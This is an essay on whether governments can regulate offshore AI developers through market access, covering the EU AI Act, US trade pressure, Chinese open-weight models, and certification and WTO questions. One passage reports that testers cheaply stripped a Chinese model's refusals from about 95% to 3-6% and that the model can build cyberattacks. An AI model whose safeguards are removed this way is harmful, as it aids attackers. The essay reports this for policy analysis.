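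The assumption that the EU provides 20% of revenue is more doubtful. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial news site. The EU would have to account for 60% of those foreign sales to provide 20% of revenue, which seems high because they also include sales in Britain, Canada, Japan, India and other countries. If the EU provided 10% of revenue, leaving would cost the company in the example only $2 billion a year. In that case, without a separate version, the company would leave once delay cost more than 5% of its profit.

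AI developers with older businesses have more to lose by leaving a market. Google's parent, Alphabet, earned 29% of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, mostly from advertising. It might keep an unprofitable AI model on sale in Europe to stay on good terms with regulators who also supervise its search engine.

Anthropic's overall margin was far below 40%. It had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 and another of $567 million in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Leaving Europe could still make the company worse off, because training a model costs the same whether or not Europeans buy it, and the company would save only what it spends on serving them. In the second quarter, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were 48% of its revenue. Even if all of that went on serving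 customers, 52 cents of each dollar of sales would be left for other expenses. After subtracting sales staff and other local costs, a reasonable guess is that the company would lose 40 cents for each dollar of European sales it gave up.

A shortage of chips would make leaving the European market cheaper. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, which suggests that it did not have enough of its own. A developer short of chips could use the ones that had served Europeans to serve customers elsewhere, and recover part of the lost profit.

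Large customers, however, give a developer a reason to stay. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, and many of its biggest clients had no long-term contract, according to *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (Wang, 2026). A bank with offices in Frankfurt and New York may want one model that it can use in both. If Anthropic left Europe, it could lose some of these customers' American business too.

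Anthropic would also find it hard to stay in Europe and defy an order to withdraw. About 47% of its 2025 sales went through distributors such as Amazon and Google. These companies have large European businesses and would probably stop offering a model the Commission had banned.

### What developers have done in Europe

Threats to leave have not meant much so far. Abiri cites a Reuters report from May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then a draft. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote two days later that the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI has since opened an office in Dublin.

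More often, developers have delayed releasing their products in the EU. Google released its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information. Anthropic's Claude website became available in the EU in May 2024, ten months after its launch in the United States and Britain. OpenAI's video generator, Sora, followed in February 2025, less than three months after its release elsewhere. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones at the end of March 2025, five months after their American release. It had blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to open up to competitors.

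Meta has withheld some models for longer. In 2024 it said it would not release its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", as Lancieri and colleagues report. The licences for its Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 multimodal models exclude individuals and companies based in the EU, but they let Europeans use products that others have built with those models. Meta therefore gave up European developers as direct users but could still reach European consumers. It launched its own AI assistant in the EU in March 2025, at first only for text.

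These cases suggest that developers would rather release a product late in Europe than delay it everywhere. They are weaker evidence about the AI Act, because most of the disputes concerned data protection or competition law, and the Act's duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025. A company that is short of computing power also has an incentive to blame regulators for a delay it would have needed anyway.

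Companies that withdraw tend to remove only the part of their service that the law covers. In 2023 Canada required large platforms to pay publishers for news. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there but kept both services running. Google threatened to remove news from its search engine, then agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year. News probably mattered less to Facebook, where people mostly read posts from friends, than to Google's search engine, which people expect to find everything.

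The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is better evidence that developers would obey. Most of the large American developers signed at least part of it. Google signed despite warning that the AI Act and the code could slow European AI. Meta refused because it thought the code went beyond the Act, but it must still show that it complies with the Act in another way.

Signing required the developers to change fairly little, however. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published their own safety frameworks before the code existed, and California now requires similar documents. The signatures show that developers will accept rules close to what they already do, but not what a company would do if the Commission told it to hold back its best model for four months.

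### How Washington changes the sum

A developer's home government can make it less risky to disobey a foreign regulator by threatening that regulator. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Ten days later, President Trump told officials to consider tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burdened American companies. In a joint statement that August, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", though the Commission insisted that its digital laws were not up for negotiation.

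The pressure became more specific over the autumn, with Washington using its own market and border as leverage against European regulation. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September for favouring its own advertising services, Trump threatened a trade investigation. In November Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to softer digital rules. After the EU fined X in December, the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named several, including Mistral, the French AI developer. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the bloc's digital laws, from entering the United States.

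Suppose again that delay would cost 5% of profit, so that the company in the example would pay $2 billion a year to obey everywhere or $1.7 billion for a separate version. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that the Commission will order its model off the market if it disobeys, disobedience would cost $3.2 billion on average, even without a fine, so it should make the separate version. If American threats reduce that chance to 40%, disobedience would cost $1.6 billion and become the cheapest choice. The threats can have this effect without changing the law, as long as the company expects the Commission to hesitate.

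It is hard to tell how much the Commission has hesitated. It did fine Google and X, and it gained its power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, as planned. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants. But European companies had asked for a delay too, and a 2024 report commissioned by the Commission's president had criticised the Act as too complex. American pressure may have helped an argument that was already gaining support in Europe.

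A firm that relocates gives up some of its home government's protection. The US government has defended American companies, but it would have less reason to start a trade dispute over a software company that had moved from California to Singapore. Singapore has little power to deter the EU with tariffs, so the EU might find the company easier to regulate after the move.

The US government can also shut a developer out of foreign markets. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Zhou, Anthropic suspended access for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions. Anthropic may have cut off Americans too because giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can require permission even inside the United States. A developer that complies with every European rule may still lose its European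 sales while such restrictions last.

A developer also can't be sure of its government's support. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Trump announced that he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated it a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, that an appeals court upheld the designation in September, and that the company has asked for a rehearing. A developer that can lose business at home this way has more reason to keep its foreign customers, and so to obey foreign regulators.

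### Four possible outcomes

Lancieri and colleagues describe these moves as a game between governments and companies. A government starts with a rule for conduct on its own territory. Companies comply, withdraw, or move the regulated activity abroad while still selling to the same customers. The government can tolerate this or extend its rule beyond its borders, and other governments may respond with laws of their own. Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible outcomes, and which one occurs depends mainly on how far governments disagree and how much companies gain from selling one product everywhere.

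| Outcome | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several local regimes | Companies can adapt to each country's rules cheaply | Consumer protection |
| International harmonisation | Differences are expensive, and governments can agree on common rules | Competition policy |
| One regime spreads (the Brussels effect) | Governments have not agreed, but companies prefer to follow the strictest rule everywhere | USB-C sockets |
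| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Control of online content |

They expect AI to fragment, with occasional co-operation between friendly countries. Governments increasingly treat AI as a national security matter, so they will not let the EU set the rules for it. Fragmentation also harms AI users less than it harms social media users, because a chatbot works just as well for a person in Madrid if her friends in Mexico use a different one.

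Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung were more optimistic about European influence in 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft. They tentatively concluded that parts of it would probably produce a Brussels effect, especially for high-risk systems from large American technology companies. Since their argument covered only parts of the Act, both forecasts could be right about different rules.

The forecast of fragmentation seems convincing for rules on what models may say, because governments disagree strongly about speech and filters are cheap, but less convincing for rules on training. Lancieri and colleagues expected the chip shortage to ease and data to become the main constraint on developers. By late 2026, however, Anthropic had committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing. The more a model costs to train, the less sense it makes to train another one just for Europe. A European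 rule on training could therefore still spread worldwide if it delays developers very little, as a duty to respect newspapers' opt-outs might. If a rule held up every release for months, developers would be more likely to leave Europeans with an older model.

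## Which offshore AI developers would market access fail to reach?

Threatening to cut off market access gives a government leverage only over developers that have something to lose in its market. A sales ban would badly hurt a company that sells online access to its model there. It might hardly affect a company with an equally powerful model if that company publishes the weights for anyone to download, uses the model only internally, or relies on funding from a government with a large home market.

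### A developer that sells online access

The software company that moved from California to Singapore is easiest to pressure if it sells access to a model that runs on its own servers. In the earlier example, leaving the EU would cost the developer $4 billion of its $20 billion annual profit. The EU could also enforce a ban through businesses within its reach, such as app stores, card companies, cloud companies and internet providers.

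Some customers would get round the ban. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, but Chinese developers have used them anyway. A joint report by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) cites federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers. Such evasion matters little if a government wants to reduce a company's income, because few ordinary customers would go to so much trouble, but it matters more if the government wants to keep a dangerous model away from a few determined people.

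### A developer that publishes its weights

A developer earns nothing when somebody downloads its weights for free, so a ban on downloads would not directly reduce its revenue. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models for some of its customer support, and DoorDash has made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. Neither had paid a Chinese developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of the House report. If the US government made Airbnb stop using Qwen, Alibaba would lose a prominent user but no income from it.

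Market access may be starting to reach more open-weight developers. The chairmen note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Many open-weight developers also sell online access to their models and, like any other online seller, would lose that income in a market that excluded them.

The businesses that distribute and run open models are easy to reach. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Airbnb as saying that it runs Chinese models only through approved service providers based in the United States. Washington could order those providers to stop, and American download sites to remove the weights, without having any power over developers such as Alibaba.

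### What a ban on Chinese models could remove

Such a ban would affect many companies. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the year before the House report. In October 2026, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose between models, were also Chinese.

The chairmen compare these models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. This comparison seems exaggerated for uses that a company knows about. DoorDash told the committees that it could take up to six months to replace a Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but that it could switch most other uses to another model almost immediately.

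The comparison may understate how hard it is to find the models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer discovered it. Companies also change the models they download. Thomson Reuters says it "substantially retrained" its version of Qwen, so a ban would have to define when a retrained model no longer counts as Chinese.

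*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the chairmen's main recommendations, which include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The chairmen also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, but they do not propose a general ban. The Trump administration has considered a milder measure, making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. These measures suit the problem fairly well, because federal contractors and large companies have a lot to lose by lying.

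Criminals have less to lose, so an import ban on AI software will not deter someone who is prepared to rob a bank. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, is already on the US Entity List, which restricts what Americans may supply to it but not what they may download from it. Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattacks without help, according to an American developer's tests. Bot Mutiny reports that testers cut the share of harmful requests the model refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. In late September and early October 2026, hackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

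No government can recall the copies that people already have, so the best time to control an open-weight model is before its release, when the developer's home government has the most power. The chairmen say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. A Chinese ban on publishing them would do more to keep the next Zhipu model from foreign criminals than an American ban could.

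### A developer that keeps its best model to itself

If the Singapore company uses its best model only to write software and do research, banning the model from Europe would not reduce its revenue. The EU's AI Act mostly exempts such models anyway. A government could still threaten sales of the company's products. If the model designed a drug that earns $2 billion a year in Europe, a rule on products made with unapproved AI would put that income at risk. But a molecule looks the same whoever designed it, so the regulator would need company records or an informant to prove the model's role.

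A young company may have nothing on sale, but it still depends on others for chips, computing power and money. American chip controls apply before training starts, the owner of a rented data centre can cut the company off, and governments can forbid their own investors to fund it. A company that already owns its chips and has enough cash needs little from abroad except replacement parts and staff. Foreign governments would find such a company the hardest private developer to influence, and would mostly have to rely on the country where it keeps its computers.

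### A developer with a state behind it

Losing foreign customers matters less to a company if its government covers the losses. The House report describes leading Chinese developers as sustained through heavy losses by state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Even a profitable company has little reason to obey if it sells mostly at home. If a developer makes only 5% of its $20 billion profit in the regulating market, leaving costs it $1 billion a year, the same amount as compliance in the earlier example. Any delay would then make leaving cheaper.

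A large home market also supplies data. The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead* reports that, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Chinese factories, warehouses and robots that use AI produce data that developers can use to improve their models. Closing Western markets would not cut off this data.

Exclusion would still hinder the Chinese government, whose State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". That is hard to achieve if foreigners may not use the models. State-backed developers also rent foreign data centres and need foreign chips, so other governments can put pressure on those suppliers. The Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) argues that Beijing wants control of the "full AI stack", which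 would remove this dependence. Banks and cloud companies inside China are much harder to use as intermediaries, because Beijing can forbid them to comply, as it did when Washington blacklisted the five refiners.

Countries other than China could support a developer in this way. For example, the EU would have just as little leverage over an American company whose revenue came from Pentagon contracts.

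### Harm before any sale

Exclusion from a market takes effect when a company tries to sell there, but some of the worst harm could happen earlier. Suppose the Singapore company finishes training a model in March, uses it internally all summer and asks in October to sell it in Europe. If thieves copy the weights in April, or the model breaks into another company's computers in June, a refusal in October would be too late to prevent the harm.

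Developers that steal another model's abilities don't need access to the victim's market either. American agencies believe that six leading Chinese developers ran large campaigns to copy American models' abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A developer that did this could keep using the resulting model at home even if it lost access to every Western market.

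The threat of losing market access can influence a developer before it sells a model, because companies look ahead. If a European regulator will ask in October how a developer protected its weights in March, the developer has a reason to protect them in March. Suppose good security costs $200 million, exclusion from Europe would cost $4 billion, and the company sees a 10% chance that poor security would get it excluded. Poor security then has an expected cost of $400 million, so the company should pay for good security. But if it sees only a 20% chance that it will ever sell the model in Europe, the expected cost falls to $80 million, and the company saves money on average by taking the risk.

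Chemical companies have prepared early for rules in this way. In October 1986 DuPont, the main American producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), announced that substitutes for the most important ones could be on sale in large amounts within five years, given the right incentives. Governments agreed to limit CFCs eleven months later. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes an industry that had begun to accept that controls were inevitable. DuPont could sell substitutes instead, but a developer whose main advantage over competitors is its secret model has no such replacement.

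A threat can also work without anyone carrying it out, so a regulator that never excludes anyone may still have had an effect. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives the example of the 2002 US tariffs on foreign steel. After the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them, the EU prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

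Deterrence works only for risks that the developer knows about. A company that wrongly believes its model is safe does not expect a penalty, so the threat of one will not make it more careful.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Governments could make exclusion more costly by acting together. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave each country to regulate its own companies. It would work roughly as follows:

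1. The organisation and national regulators agree on minimum standards. Countries might have to license the largest models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
2. The organisation checks whether each country has adopted the standards and can enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
3. Certified countries refuse imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop exporting chips to those countries.
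4. In a stricter version, a country has to write these trade limits into its own law before it can be certified.

The proposal draws on aviation, where the United States checks whether other countries meet International Civil Aviation Organization standards and can ban the airlines of those that don't.

Certification would change how governments treat companies that relocate. Singapore might welcome the software company for its jobs and taxes without scrutinising its models much. It would have to scrutinise them more if one badly regulated developer could cause other Singaporean exporters to lose customers. The proposal could also reach a company that never sells its model. Licensed data centres could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer, and the import rule would cover AI used to develop a product, such as the drug in the earlier example.

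The import rule may be too broad to be credible, though. Companies now use AI to write software, answer customers and design products, so enforcing it strictly would stop much of a country's trade. If a government threatened to ban nearly everything from Singapore over one data centre, people might not believe it. A ban on a narrower list of products would be more credible and easier to enforce.

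The stricter version removes the temptation to leave enforcement to others, because every member must restrict trade to keep its certificate. But Trager and colleagues warn that if a key market left, others might follow and the agreement could collapse. The proposal also leaves out military and intelligence AI, so a state-backed developer could escape part of it by working directly for its government.

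Writing the common standards would be difficult too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that some countries ban certain uses of AI, while others allow them on conditions. An agreement that followed one approach would fit badly into the law of a country that takes the other. Governments could instead concentrate on chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal by the researcher Haydn Belfield for a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such an agreement could reach a developer that sells nothing, because the developer would still need chips to train its models.

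### What the ozone treaty did

The best precedent for trade limits of this kind is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A country that stayed out could have kept making cheap CFCs and taken over the business of those that joined. The treaty's trade rules, in UNEP's *Article 4*, made this less attractive. Members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. They also agreed to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to stop importing them from non-members.

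The rules let the members allow trade with a non-member if they found that it fully complied with the treaty's limits and had supplied the data to prove it. An AI agreement could make the same exception for a country that regulates its developers properly but cannot join for political reasons.

By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol, and every UN member has since joined. The trade limits probably helped, but developing countries also received financial aid and an extra ten years to phase out most of the chemicals, and substitutes turned out to be cheaper than industry had predicted. Some evidence suggests that trade can also work as a reward. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that countries ratified amendments to the Protocol faster where they had liberalised trade, although countries that open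 their markets may also be keener on treaties generally.

CFCs were easier to control than AI. A customs officer can test the gas in a cylinder, whereas model weights cross borders over the internet. The treaty's members also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible, largely because the finished product showed no trace of the chemical. A regulator would have the same difficulty with a drug designed by an unapproved model.

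### With 60% of sales at stake

The hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual profit shows how much a coalition could gain. Compliance still costs it $1 billion a year, or 5% of its profit, and it cannot make a separate version, so the break-even delay is always 5 percentage points below the share of profit at stake.

| Share of profit in the regulating markets | Annual cost of leaving | Break-even delay, as a share of worldwide profit |
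|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 billion | 0% |
| 20% | $4 billion | 15% |
| 30% | $6 billion | 25% |
| 60% | $12 billion | 55% |

If 60% of its sales and profit are at stake, the company will accept delays that cost up to 55% of its worldwide profit, compared with 15% when only the EU acts. If each week of delay costs 1% of annual profit, the longest delay it will accept rises from 15 weeks to 55. In practice the coalition could probably delay a release for longer, because most of the company's competitors would have to wait too.

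If the company could make a separate version for an extra $0.5 billion, it would comply everywhere as long as delay cost less than about 6% of its profit. With only the EU's 20% at stake, that limit would be about 3%. A coalition would therefore also help improve the model that the rest of the world receives.

For an American developer, a coalition this large would have to include the United States. About two-thirds of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from the United States, so all other countries together could have threatened only a third of it. On the example's assumptions, the break-even delay would then be about 28%. If a coalition covered 60% of the company's profit, and the United States accounted for half of that share and then withdrew, the break-even delay would fall from 55% to 25%.

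The members would also have to agree on one set of rules. If three members had different sets of rules that each cost $1 billion to follow, compliance would cost $3 billion and the break-even delay would fall to 45%.

Barrett warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. A coalition that excludes a good model also hurts the businesses and people who use it, and they will complain. Washington has hesitated to cut off China's largest banks for a similar reason. The threat of exclusion is most believable when users have a good alternative. The chairmen say American businesses lack one in open-weight models. In the ranking they cite, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six from China.

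### Would trade law allow it?

WTO members have promised not to discriminate between one another's goods, but the rules have exceptions. The case closest to jurisdictional certification concerned sea turtles. In 1989 Congress banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that could kill turtles, unless the US government certified that the exporting country protected them about as well as the United States did. American shrimp boats had to use nets with a device that let turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained that the United States was using its market to dictate how they fished.

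In the 1998 Shrimp-Turtle case, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a country could, in principle, make access to its market depend on how foreigners caught shrimp. It found that the United States had a "sufficient nexus" with the turtles because they migrated through American waters. The United States still lost because of how it had applied its law. It had insisted that other countries adopt essentially the same programme as its own, negotiated seriously with only some of them, and refused shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boat had used the right device.

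The United States then agreed to accept programmes that worked equally well, tried to negotiate with the complainants, and let in shrimp from boats that used the device. Malaysia challenged the ban again and lost in 2001.

These rulings suggest that members of an AI agreement should negotiate with the countries they might exclude and accept different rules that achieve the same result. They should probably also admit careful companies from uncertified countries. That would weaken the pressure on Singapore to regulate its other companies, because the best ones could get certified on their own. The legal risk is therefore highest for the version of the proposal that would put the most pressure on host countries.

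Online access to a model is probably a service, and services have different trade rules from goods. The services agreement has no equivalent of the natural resources exception that the United States used for turtles, but it does allow measures necessary to protect public order or human life and health. Countries owe foreign companies market access and equal treatment only in the sectors they have listed, though they must not discriminate between foreign countries even in other sectors. The lists date mostly from the 1990s and do not mention AI models. Many include computer services, and lawyers could argue about whether that category covers a chatbot.

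A coalition that held Chinese models to rules it did not enforce against its own developers would have the same problem the United States had at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2005. Antigua and Barbuda, home to many gambling websites, had complained about American laws against online betting. The WTO's Appellate Body found that a complete ban amounted to a quota of zero in a sector the United States had opened. It accepted that the laws protected public morals, but the United States could not show that they treated American horse-racing sites the same way as foreign ones.

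Trager and colleagues think their proposal would probably pass WTO review. WTO judges consider how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Preventing mass deaths is clearly an important goal, and common standards would make the rules look less like protectionism. Their case is strongest for a model that could help someone make a weapon anywhere in the world. It is weaker for a ban on every product made with the help of AI from an uncertified country, since narrower measures would be available.

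Governments may prefer to rely on the national security exception, which covers what a country "considers necessary" to protect its essential interests. But in 2019 a WTO panel held that it could review such claims, and that some are valid only during a war or another emergency in international relations. Ordinary rivalry over AI might not qualify as such an emergency.

The WTO would be slow to stop a coalition. Its Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments. The EU, China, Singapore and others have agreed on a substitute, but the United States has not joined it. A country that wins its case may eventually impose retaliatory tariffs. The EU could use such tariffs to put pressure on the United States in a dispute over steel, but Singapore could do little damage to a coalition that buys 60% of what Singapore's developers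 sell.
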